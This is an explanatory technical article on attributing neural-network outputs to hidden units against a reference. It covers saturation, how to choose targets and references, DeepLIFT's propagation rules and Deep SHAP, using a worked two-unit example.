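# Reference-based attribution to units in neural networks

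## What it means to credit an output to a unit

Reference-based attribution methods are used to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. They compare the network's run on the input with its run on a chosen reference, such as a black image, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the network's internal components. A component with a large positive share did much to raise the output above its reference level, and one with a negative share lowered it. Such explanations are needed because nobody designs the components by hand, there may be millions of them, and the output alone doesn't show which ones mattered.

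### Layers, units and gradients

A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and the output a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Between the input and output are hidden layers, which are made of simple calculators called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a function to the sum. That function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. With weights 2 and −4 and a bias of 1, a neuron that receives 3 and 1 computes 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 and outputs 3. If it receives 3 and 2, the sum is −1 and the output is 0.

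A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Training adjusts the network's weights and biases in small steps until its outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, so the activations vary only with the input.

In attribution, a unit is whichever component receives a score, such as a single neuron or a whole channel. Channels belong to convolutional layers, which most image networks have and in which many neurons share one set of weights. Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, describe a small filter, perhaps 5 pixels by 5, that slides across the picture and does the same calculation at every position. The results form a grid, called a channel, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters tend to pick up edges or blotches of colour, and later ones whole honeycombs or wheels.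 The first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest has 96 channels of 55 by 55 neurons, or 290,400 neurons, so its scores are easier to read by channel than by neuron.

The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when the unit's activation changes by a tiny amount. If the gradient is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03, and if it is zero, a tiny change has almost no effect. Training depends on gradients, so standard software computes them for every unit in one backward pass through the layers. Of the available measures of influence, the gradient therefore takes the least compute and is the obvious one to try first.

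### What a unit responds to and what it does

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a high score for "car", and one channel in a middle layer is strongly active. Unit attribution aims to determine whether the channel's activity raised the car score, lowered it or made no difference. What the channel responds to, which could be wheels or any dark circle, is a separate question. So is which pixels raised the score, those of the car or those of the road underneath it.

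What a unit responds to and whether it mattered to a prediction are different questions, but they are easy to confuse because their answers look alike. A common way to find out what a unit responds to is to adjust an image until the unit's activation is as high as possible. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that the resulting pictures indicate the unit's function but do not show whether it mattered to any prediction. Neuroscience distinguishes a cell's receptive field, which is the range of inputs that excite it, from its projective field, which is the effect it has further along. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply both terms to artificial networks in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, and argue that most interpretability work covers only the receptive field because it studies activations.

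Using the activation itself as the score has two problems. First, the later layers may give a strongly active unit almost no weight. A network that recognises cars needs edge detectors, but those detectors respond to every edge in the picture, including the ones in the trees behind the car. Second, the later weights may be negative. If a unit with activation 5 feeds into the next sum with a weight of −2, it lowers that sum by 10, yet its activation looks the same as that of a unit that raises the sum, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Melander and colleagues computed the effects of channels on the top score for 50,000 images in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. At every layer they examined, the effects were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were.

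Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether the more active filters in an image classifier have larger effects on its output. They switched off filters one at a time and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. Over 100 images, the correlation between a filter's activation and the fall in score was 0.07, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. In a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, it was 0.19. Their own score, which takes account of what happens after the unit, reached 0.79 and 0.88 on the same two tests. The exact values deserve some caution, because the image figures rest on only ten high-ranking filters per picture and removing one filter at a time can itself miss some effects. Still, these limitations do not easily explain a correlation as low as 0.07.

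The opposite mistake is to overlook a unit because its activation is zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a small network in which a ReLU's activation falls from 2 on the reference input to 0 on the actual input, causing the output to drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Someone who looked only at the actual run would see the zero and miss the unit's effect.

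### How much, relative to what?

A unit's share in an output depends on what its activation is compared with. In a network with a single unit, whose activation is h and whose output is 3h, an activation of 5 gives an output of 15. Crediting the unit with all 15 implicitly compares its activation with 0. If the unit's activation is usually 4, the output is usually 12, so this input's departure from the usual accounts for only 3 of the 15. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the unit's effect relative to an activation of 0, and the second measures its effect relative to its usual activation.

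Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that attribution needs a comparison because people ordinarily assign blame by comparison. Someone who says that ice caused a fall is comparing the walk with the same walk without ice. In a network, the reference, which many papers call the baseline, corresponds to the walk without ice.

The target is the single number being explained, such as the car score. The difference from reference of any quantity is its value on the actual input minus its value on the reference. A unit's contribution is the share of the target's difference from reference that a method assigns to that unit. A method has the property of completeness if the contributions of all units in a layer add up to the whole of that difference. One unit's contribution can then rise only if another's falls or the total changes. Completeness does not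 determine the individual contributions, which can differ between complete methods even in a very small network.

### The two-unit example

The network takes one number, x, as its input. Its hidden layer has two units, h1 and h2, and its output is y:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(x − 1)

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

The first unit copies any positive input. The second does the same with a delay, staying at zero until x passes 1. The output formula contains a ReLU too, but its effect is easy to state: y equals h1 + h2 as long as that sum is below 1, and it stays at 1 from there on. In short, y = min(1, h1 + h2). The actual input is x = 2 and the reference is x = 0. This is what happens on the way from one to the other:

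| x | h1 | h2 | y | Gradient of y with respect to h1 and to h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | drops from 1 to 0 here |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 (actual input) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

At the actual input, the two units' activations are 2 and 1, and the target, y, is 1. On the reference, all three are 0, so y differs from its reference value by 1. All of that difference passes through the two units because there is no other route from x to y.

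However, both gradients in the last row are zero. The sum h1 + h2 is 3, far beyond the point where y stops rising, so a small change in either unit does not change y. Multiplying each gradient by its unit's activation still gives zero. A gradient-based score at x = 2 therefore assigns zero to both units, although together they raised y from 0 to 1.

This is the saturation problem. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the same two inputs, 0 and 2. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network whose output levels off as in the two-unit example, and shows that removing one input at a time also fails. In the two-unit example, setting h1 to 0 leaves an activation of 1, which is enough to keep y at 1, and setting h2 to 0 leaves 2, which is more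 than enough. Because y falls only when both are 0, someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Saturation also occurs outside toy cases. Some networks use the sigmoid function instead of the ReLU. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so its gradient is close to zero when its input is very large or very negative. Redundancy has a similar effect. If a classifier can recognise a car by its wheels or its windscreen, and the photograph shows both, the score may barely change when one is removed. Small changes matter less when there is more evidence, and gradients measure only the effect of small changes. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it a limitation that the plain gradient uses no reference and describes the output's behaviour only at one input.

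The comparison with x = 0 at least restores the right total. It leaves open how h1 and h2 should share the 1, and there are several reasonable answers:

- Two thirds to h1 and one third to h2. The output formula treats the two activations alike, and h1's is twice as large.
- Half each. Either unit would have sufficed to bring y to 1 without the other, so neither has the better claim.
- Everything to h1. As x rises from 0, y has already reached 1 before h2 leaves zero, and h2 then adds nothing.

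Each division is complete, since the shares add up to 1, and each rests on a true statement about the network. They differ in which hypothetical changes they consider: scaling both units up together, switching them on in either order, or moving the input and letting the units follow. Attribution methods also differ in which of these changes they use, and some of their disagreements arise only from this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues strongly favour one method, but in a comparable case, where two complete methods divide the credit differently, they say a preference for either seems "somewhat subjective".

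The choice of reference matters as much as the rule for sharing credit. If the reference were x = 1 instead of x = 0, y would be 1 in both runs, so there would be no difference to explain. The units would still change, h1 from 1 to 2 and h2 from 0 to 1, but their combined effect on y would be zero.

### Origins of the methods

The problem of redundant units predates the current methods. In *Who Does What?* (2000), Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin studied small, artificially evolved networks that steered simulated foraging agents. They found a neuron's contribution "quite elusive and ill defined", so they borrowed the lesion experiment from neuroscience, disabling sets of neurons and measuring the loss in performance. They also tested the approach on a ten-neuron network built by hand. Scoring its neurons by how closely their activity tracked performance gave high credit to one that had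 no significant effect, and lesioning one neuron at a time missed three that backed one another up. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) developed the multiple-lesion approach further. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, and *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) continued that work on evolved agents.

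A decade later, researchers returned to the subject, this time mainly to study the inputs of much larger networks. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT, which compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the layers. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from the reference to the actual input. In 2018 Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to hidden units and called the result conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) pointed out in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that many existing methods could already score hidden units, but few researchers had used them that way.

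## Choosing the output to explain and the reference

Someone who wants to know why a classifier answered "car" has to choose which number to explain and which run of the network to use as the reference before computing any contributions. Either choice can change which units rank highest. *GANMEX*, a 2021 paper on explaining one class against another, argues that researchers usually treat the choice of reference as an afterthought.

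### Scores and probabilities

The last layer of an image classifier produces one number per class, called a score or logit, which can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. A function called softmax then turns the scores s into probabilities p. For each class c, it raises e to the power of the score and divides by the sum over all classes:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The user sees the probability, but a probability can't exceed 1, so as a target it saturates in the same way as y in the two-unit example. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a yes-or-no classifier, which uses a sigmoid instead of softmax. The score is x1 + x2, and both inputs are 0 on the reference, which gives a probability of 0.5. If x1 rises to 50 and x2 stays at 0, the probability is very close to 1, and x1 receives the whole difference of 0.5. If both inputs rise to 100, the probability is still very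 close to 1, and each input receives 0.25. The contribution of x1 has halved, even though x1 adds twice as much to the score as before. With the score as the target, its contributions would be 50 and 100.

The score has a weakness of its own, which is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If every class score rises by 10, no probability changes. A unit could therefore add 10 to the car score and have no effect on the answer, because it adds 10 to all the other scores too. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the unit's mean contribution over all n classes from its contribution C_c to class c:

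C′_c = C_c − (1/n) Σ_j C_j

Suppose there are three classes, and a unit contributes 5 to "car", 4 to "truck" and 0 to "bird". The mean is 3, so the corrected contributions are 2, 1 and −3. A unit that contributes 5 to each class has a corrected contribution of 0 to each.

Some experimental evidence supports explaining scores rather than probabilities. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to give a fixed wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appeared in the picture. Since they knew which pixels caused the wrong answer, they could check whether attribution methods found them. Integrated gradients and related methods did better when they explained scores. Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their average gradients, did better with probabilities. The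 choice made less difference as the number of classes grew. These tests evaluated attributions to pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden units.

### Why this class and not that one

People who ask why a network answered "car" often have an alternative in mind, such as "truck". In that case, the output to explain is the car score minus the truck score. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it keeps growing after the car probability has levelled off near 1. Anything that raises both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged.

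Explaining the contrast requires no new method, because attribution methods of this kind are additive in the target. A unit's contribution to the difference between two scores is its contribution to the first minus its contribution to the second, with signs kept. The unit in the three-class example contributes 5 − 4 = 1 to "car rather than truck" and 5 − 0 = 5 to "car rather than bird". It therefore does a lot to separate vehicles from birds and little to separate one vehicle from another, which cannot be seen from its contribution of 5 to the car score alone. Subtracting the mean over classes does not change a contrast, because the same mean is subtracted from both terms. The corrected contribution is itself a contrast between one class and the average of all classes.

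Shrikumar and colleagues used such differences on handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, they subtracted each pixel's contribution to the new digit from its contribution to "8". They then erased the pixels with the largest positive results, up to 157 pixels (a fifth of the image), and measured how far the difference between the two digits' scores moved towards the new digit.

For hidden units, Melander and colleagues mostly explained the highest class score. They wanted a single target per image because contributions for every image, unit and class would have formed an array too large to analyse. Their software can also explain the sum of the few highest scores, or the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. A positive contribution to entropy means the unit made the network less certain. When they explained a contrast between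 classes instead, the contributions were concentrated in about as few channels as with the highest score. For networks that play games or steer vehicles, the output to explain could also be a value estimate or an action.

### How the reference changes the scores

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give an example with two investments. The final capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. Someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and ends up with $115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But compared with investing nothing, the first contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

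A different reference can reverse that order. Suppose the investor puts 100,000 into the first investment every year, but the 1,000 in the second is new this year. Relative to a usual year, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 10,000. In most of these methods, anything that equals its reference value scores zero, however heavily the network relies on it. Conductance can be an exception for hidden units, because it adds up a unit's effect along the path from the reference input to the actual input. A unit can therefore have a nonzero score even if its activation is the same at both ends.

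The same thing happens in the two-unit example, where the actual activations are 2 and 1. The table divides the difference in y in proportion to how far each unit has moved from its reference activation, the rule that gave two thirds and one third in the first section:

| Reference | h1 and h2 on the reference | y on the reference | Difference to share | Contribution of h1 | Contribution of h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
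| x = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| x = 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Both units score zero when the reference is x = 1 because y is flat from there to x = 2. The gradients that path methods add up are all zero, and DeepLIFT has no change in the output to pass back to the units.

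In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) measured the effect of the reference in a trained network. They generated data in which the outcome was X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise, trained a network on 2,000 cases, and computed integrated gradients for 1,000 new ones. X1 had a mean of 0 and X2 a mean of 2. When they moved the reference from zero to the mean of each variable, the scores of X2, X3 and X4 shifted downwards, most visibly those of X2. Because X2 enters the outcome with a coefficient of 1, a case with X2 = 2.1 should get a score of about 2.1 for X2 relative to zero, but only about 0.1 relative to the mean. X2 could therefore fall from the top of the ranking to near the bottom even though the network and the case stayed the same.

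Koenen and Wright conclude that different references are the main reason why attribution methods appear to give conflicting results. They tested this on simulated tables with uncorrelated variables, and scored inputs rather than hidden units. But scores change with the reference because of how the methods define a contribution, so the same should happen for hidden units. In an additive setting like theirs, a new reference shifts all of one variable's scores by the same amount. Comparisons of one variable across cases therefore remain valid, but comparisons between variables within a case may not.

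### Kinds of reference

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used an input of all zeros because the background pixels are zero. The contributions then describe how the pen strokes change the output compared with a blank image.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied integrated gradients to a picture of a killer whale with a black image as the reference, and the black parts of the animal received no credit. Any single-colour reference has the same problem with objects of its colour. Outside images, zero may not be a neutral value. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical network that uses blood sugar. A level of 0 would be fatal, but with zero as the reference, its contribution would be exactly zero.

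Scoring hidden units reduces the problem but does not remove it. An all-black image has no outline, so a channel that responds to the outline of a bird has a different activation on the two images and can receive credit. A channel that responds equally to the blackbird and the black image still gets no credit under most methods. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data were prepared. Many networks receive inputs with the mean already subtracted, so an input of zeros represents the average input rather than an empty one.

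Blurred or shuffled copies of an input can serve as references that keep part of its information and destroy the rest. A blurred photograph keeps the colours and the rough layout, so the comparison measures the effect of the fine detail. Smooth areas hardly change when blurred, so they receive little credit even if the network relied on their colour. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues averaged the results over several shuffled copies of each sequence. A shuffled copy contains the same letters in a different order, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order and gives no credit for the proportions of the letters, even if the network relied on them. Shrikumar and colleagues also got sensible results with a reference made of the typical frequencies of the four letters.

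Sturmfels and colleagues tried to avoid blind spots by using a reference in which every pixel is as far as possible from its actual value. No pixel then equals its reference, but the reference looks like a crude photographic negative and still contains much of the original picture. If the reference is random noise, some pixels will match the picture by chance, which is a milder problem.

With the **dataset mean** as the reference, attributions explain how this input differs from the average one. Anything at its average value gets no credit, even if the network depends on it. The mean may also be an input that could never occur. In Koenen and Wright's data, the feature X4 was 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so no case had its mean value of 0.4.

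**A paired input.** Comparing two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a street with and without a pedestrian, asks the narrowest question. The contributions then show which units transmitted the effect of the pedestrian, and everything the two pictures share gets no credit. Making the pair can go wrong, though. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator replaces the dog with more background, the new picture contains even more snow, which this network treats as evidence for a husky. If the generator replaces the background, it puts the snow back.

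**Zero in a hidden layer.** One can also set the reference activations directly to zero, without using a reference input, as Melander and colleagues usually do for image classifiers. This is convenient, but there may be no input that makes every unit in the layer zero, because biases can keep some units active even on a black image. Such a unit then gets credit for its activity on the black image as well as for what the photograph added. Taking the reference activations from a run on the black image, as DeepLIFT does, credits the unit only for what the photograph added.

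### Averaging over many references

If no single reference is neutral, one can use many. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that draws its references from the training data. For each draw, the method picks a training example x′ and a random number α between 0 and 1, and computes the gradient of the target f at a point part of the way from x′ to the actual input x. The contribution of input i is the average over all draws of

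(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

With enough draws, the contributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references. In the last row of the table above, 0.32 and 0.18 likewise sum to 0.5, which is y minus its average reference value. For hidden units, the layer's activations can replace x and x′. Deep SHAP applies the same kind of averaging to DeepLIFT.

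Averaging attributions over many references removes most of the blind spots. Few training images are black exactly where a blackbird is, so its feathers differ from most of the references. In another of Koenen and Wright's simulations, only 10 of 20 variables affected the outcome, and methods that averaged over references identified those 10 better than methods that used only the mean as a reference. Researchers still disagree about which averaged methods satisfy which axioms.

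Averaging over many references takes more computing time and answers a vaguer question. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients were further from completeness than integrated gradients with a fixed reference. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. An average can also hide differences between references. In the two-unit example, h1's average contribution is 0.32, but its contribution is not 0.32 relative to any of the three references. References drawn from the whole training set also mix trucks, mushrooms and cats, so someone who wants to know why a network classifies a picture as a car and not a truck could draw references only from pictures of trucks.

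### What the network makes of the reference

A reference that looks empty to a person may still make the network favor some classes. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, gave a black image to VGG19, a classifier with 1,000 classes. If the image favored no class, each would get a probability of 0.001. VGG19 gave "matchstick" 0.076, "nematode" 0.057 and "digital clock" 0.03. When a photograph of a matchstick is compared with a black image, there is therefore less of the "matchstick" probability to explain than there would be with a reference that favored no class.

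Lerma and Lucas adjusted the black image slightly until all the probabilities lay between 0.0001 and 0.0036. When they used the adjusted image as the reference for a hidden layer, the heatmaps for their test photograph barely changed. This suggests that a modest bias at the reference need not distort the scores much, though one photograph is too few to conclude that such biases are harmless.

A more serious worry is that the network may never have seen anything like the reference, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary. Picard and colleagues tested 11 ways of replacing parts of an image, including noise, constant values and blurring. For each, they measured how much it lowered the class scores, as a sign of how much information it removed, and how far the altered image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the standard replacements, those that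 removed more information also took the image further from the training data. Even when the replacement covered the whole image, the networks confidently predicted some class in most cases.

Picard and colleagues studied replacements used to test attributions, but choosing a reference to compute them poses the same dilemma. For each network, they constructed an image that brings the activations just before the final layer close to zero. This removed more information while staying closer to the training data, although an image made for one network may not be neutral for another. Using real inputs as references does not entirely solve the problem either. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that path methods also evaluate the network on blends of the reference and the actual input, and a blend of two photographs does not normally look like a real photograph. Their survey of references does not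 identify a best choice.

### A procedure

Since no reference suits every question, it helps to make the choice openly and to test how much depends on it:

1. **State the contrast in words.** For example: "Why did the network favour car over truck, compared with the same street without the vehicle?" The first half of the sentence fixes the target and the second half fixes the reference. If the second half would have to be "compared with a black rectangle", and nobody wants to know that, another reference is probably better.
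2. **Check the output at the reference.** Run the reference through the network and write down the target's value. If it is close to the value on the actual input, there is little to divide, as with x = 1 in the two-unit example. It is also worth looking at the other classes, in case the network confidently sees a matchstick.
3. **Repeat with a second reference.** Choose one that fits the sentence equally well, such as a photograph of the same street taken at another time. A reference that answers a different question should give different scores, so it is a poor test of stability.
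4. **Report how far the ranking moves.** Count how many of the ten highest-ranked units stay in the top ten, or compute a rank correlation over all units. If a unit ranks high with only one of the two references, name that reference whenever citing the unit's score.

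## Propagating differences from the reference: DeepLIFT

Once the target and the reference are chosen, DeepLIFT divides the target's difference from reference among the units. It works backwards from the output. At each step, it divides the credit one quantity has received among the quantities that feed into it. By the time the calculation reaches the input, every hidden unit on the way has a contribution.

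### Multipliers and the chain rule

The whole calculation takes two runs forwards and one pass backwards:

1. Run the actual input through the network. Record every activation, and also the sum that each neuron computes before it applies its ReLU or other nonlinear function.
2. Do the same with the reference.
3. Subtract the reference numbers from the actual ones. This gives a difference from reference, Δh, for every unit h, and Δt for the target t.
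4. Starting at the target, go back through the layers and compute a multiplier for every unit.
5. Multiply each unit's multiplier by its difference from reference. The result is its contribution.

If C(h→t) is the contribution of unit h to target t, the multiplier is

m(h→t) = C(h→t) / Δh

A derivative is the same kind of ratio for a tiny change. A multiplier covers the full change from reference to actual input, so it can be well above zero where the gradient is zero. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If h affects t only through the quantities k_1, k_2 and so on in the next layer, then

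m(h→t) = Σ_j m(h→k_j) × m(k_j→t)

Shrikumar and colleagues prove that this chain rule preserves completeness, meaning that if the contributions add up correctly at every step, they also add up correctly over the whole network. DeepLIFT therefore needs only a rule for each type of step.

The linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σ_i w_i x_i, then Δy = Σ_i w_i Δx_i, and the multiplier of x_i is its weight, w_i. The bias b is the same in both runs and cancels, so DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to biases.

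The Rescale rule applies to functions of a single number, such as the ReLU. Since y = f(x) has only one input, that input must account for all of Δy, so the multiplier is Δy / Δx. If a ReLU's input rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, and the multiplier is 3/4.

These two rules are enough to score the two-unit example. Its output is y = 1 − r, where r = ReLU(s) and s = 1 − h1 − h2. The fifth column is the multiplier from each quantity to y:

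| Quantity | On the reference | On the actual input | Difference | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| s | 1 | −2 | −3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The inner ReLU's input falls by 3, but its output falls by only 1 because it can't go below zero. Its multiplier is therefore 1/3. Both units enter s with a weight of −1, and r enters y with a weight of −1, so each unit's multiplier is (−1) × 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. The units changed by 2 and 1, so they receive contributions of 2/3 and 1/3, although both gradients are zero.

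The last row applies the chain rule along two routes, one through each unit. The first unit's ReLU has a multiplier of 1. The second unit's ReLU has a multiplier of 1/2, because its input rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) and its output rises by 1. Adding the two routes gives x a multiplier of 1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, so its contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

In a network with a million units, the same backward pass would produce a million multipliers. A channel's contribution is the sum of its neurons' contributions. To explain "car rather than truck", we start the backward pass with a multiplier of 1 at the car score and −1 at the truck score. Each additional target needs another backward pass but can reuse the two forward runs.

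The contributions of the units in a layer add up to Δt, so adding scores from two successive layers would count the same difference twice. Many image networks have connections that skip layers. The units in a skipped layer account for only part of Δt, and the skip connections carry the rest.

The backward pass can also continue from selected units only. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses DeepLIFT this way to show which parts of an image affected the output through a chosen set of concepts in a vision network's last hidden layer.

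### Inputs that cancel: the RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can hide a unit that the output depends on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the smaller of two numbers, which a network can compute with one ReLU:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

A network might take the minimum of two activations when its output should depend on two pieces of evidence together, because the minimum is only as large as the weaker one. If two units have activations a = 3 and b = 1, and both are 0 on the reference, the output rises from 0 to 1. It would have stayed at 0 if either activation had.

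The inner sum s = a − b rises from 0 to 2, and so does r = ReLU(s). By the Rescale rule, the ReLU's multiplier is 2/2 = 1. Unit a contributes 3 to the output directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. Unit b contributes only through the ReLU, where its two minus signs cancel, so its contribution is 1. All the credit goes to b, although b could not have raised the output without a. If a were 0.9 and b still 1, all the credit would go to a.

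The RevealCancel rule separates the changes that push a sum up from those that push it down. Write Δs⁺ for the total of the first group and Δs⁻ for the total of the second. The rule measures the effect of each group twice, once without the other group and once with it, and takes the average. For r = f(s) with reference value s⁰, this gives

Δr⁺ = ½[f(s⁰ + Δs⁺) − f(s⁰)] + ½[f(s⁰ + Δs⁻ + Δs⁺) − f(s⁰ + Δs⁻)]

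Δr⁻ = ½[f(s⁰ + Δs⁻) − f(s⁰)] + ½[f(s⁰ + Δs⁺ + Δs⁻) − f(s⁰ + Δs⁺)]

The two groups then have separate multipliers, Δr⁺/Δs⁺ and Δr⁻/Δs⁻. In the example, a pushes the sum up by 3 and b pushes it down by 1:

Δr⁺ = ½[3 − 0] + ½[2 − 0] = 2.5

Δr⁻ = ½[0 − 0] + ½[2 − 3] = −0.5

These add up to 2, as they should. Since r enters the output with a minus sign, a receives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and b receives 0.5. Whenever the reference is zero and both numbers are positive, the rule gives each unit half of the smaller number.

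Within each group, RevealCancel divides credit in proportion to the changes, as Rescale does. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the rules differ mainly in how they divide the interactions between the two groups. In the two-unit example, both units push s down, so they belong to the same group and RevealCancel also gives them 2/3 and 1/3.

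One drawback of RevealCancel is that it can pass credit through neurons whose output doesn't change from the reference. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(z − 2), and its inputs change z by +3 and −2.5 from a reference of 0. The neuron outputs 0 in both runs. Rescale assigns both inputs zero, while RevealCancel assigns them +0.5 and −0.5. If inputs below the threshold are only noise, Rescale's attribution is better.

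Both effects appeared when Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect whether two short patterns occurred together in simulated DNA. In sequences that contained both patterns, Rescale occasionally gave a clear copy of one of them a score of zero or less, while RevealCancel never did. But using RevealCancel in the convolutional layers, whose neurons detect patterns and are often inactive, made the scores noisier. Scores were cleanest with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. In a later paper on hidden neurons, Shrikumar and colleagues give this combination as the default in version 0.6.6 of their software. On handwritten digits, however, using RevealCancel throughout the network worked better.

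### When a difference is close to zero

The multiplier Δy/Δx can have a very small denominator. As x approaches its reference value, the ratio approaches the derivative, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient there. This choice hardly affects the contribution of x, which is the multiplier times the small Δx. It can greatly affect the contributions of earlier units, because x may be a sum where two large changes have cancelled to leave it near its reference value.

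The formula for min(a, b) shows the problem when a and b both rise from 0 to 1. The inner sum a − b is 0 in both runs, where the ReLU bends and has no single slope. Rescale gives the whole output to a if the software uses a slope of 0 there, and to b if it uses a slope of 1. The contributions add up to 1 either way, so checking the total would not reveal that the attribution depended on this choice.

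RevealCancel also needs a precaution for differences of zero. In the same example, the ReLU's output has a difference of zero that consists of +0.5 from a and −0.5 from b. A multiplier of zero in the next step would remove both parts and again leave a with all the credit. The linear rule therefore assigns half of the weight to the positive part of the next sum and half to the negative part, so each unit receives 0.5.

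Kakati and Puhan (2026) extend DeepLIFT to a newer type of image network in *MambaLIFT* and show that a completeness check can miss errors of this kind. They planted four faults in their own software, including a wrong derivative for differences of exactly zero. With that fault, the contributions still added up correctly, and they detected it only when they moved the reference very close to the actual input and compared the multipliers with ordinary gradients, which they should have matched.

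### Deep SHAP: many references

Deep SHAP runs the same propagation for each of many references and averages the contributions. For the two-unit example with references x = 0, 0.5 and 1, Deep SHAP with the Rescale rule assigns 0.32 to h1 and 0.18 to h2, the averages from the previous section's table.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, originally used one reference, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, corrected this by averaging the contributions instead of the references, which generally gives a different result. They also show that the set of references changes what is being explained. A network that predicted deaths within 15 years gave a 67-year-old man a high risk. His age and sex explained most of it when he was compared with the general population,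 but neither mattered much when he was compared with other men over 60, and there may have been no cause for concern.

Deep SHAP is named after Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all orders in which the units could be switched on. Deep SHAP approximates these values, but its averaging over references is exact. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the exact Shapley values for each single reference gives the Shapley values for the whole set. DeepLIFT's result for a single reference is also exact if the network is linear. In other networks, DeepLIFT solves each small step and passes the result back in proportion, as if the steps did not interact.

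The two-unit example shows how large the resulting error can be. Relative to x = 0, either unit alone would raise y to 1, so whichever is added first gets all the credit and the Shapley values are 0.5 each. DeepLIFT gives 2/3 and 1/3. Averaged over the three references, the Shapley values are 0.25 each, while Deep SHAP gives 0.32 and 0.18. Using more references makes the average less variable but does not remove this kind of error, which is why *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls DeepLIFT's estimates biased.

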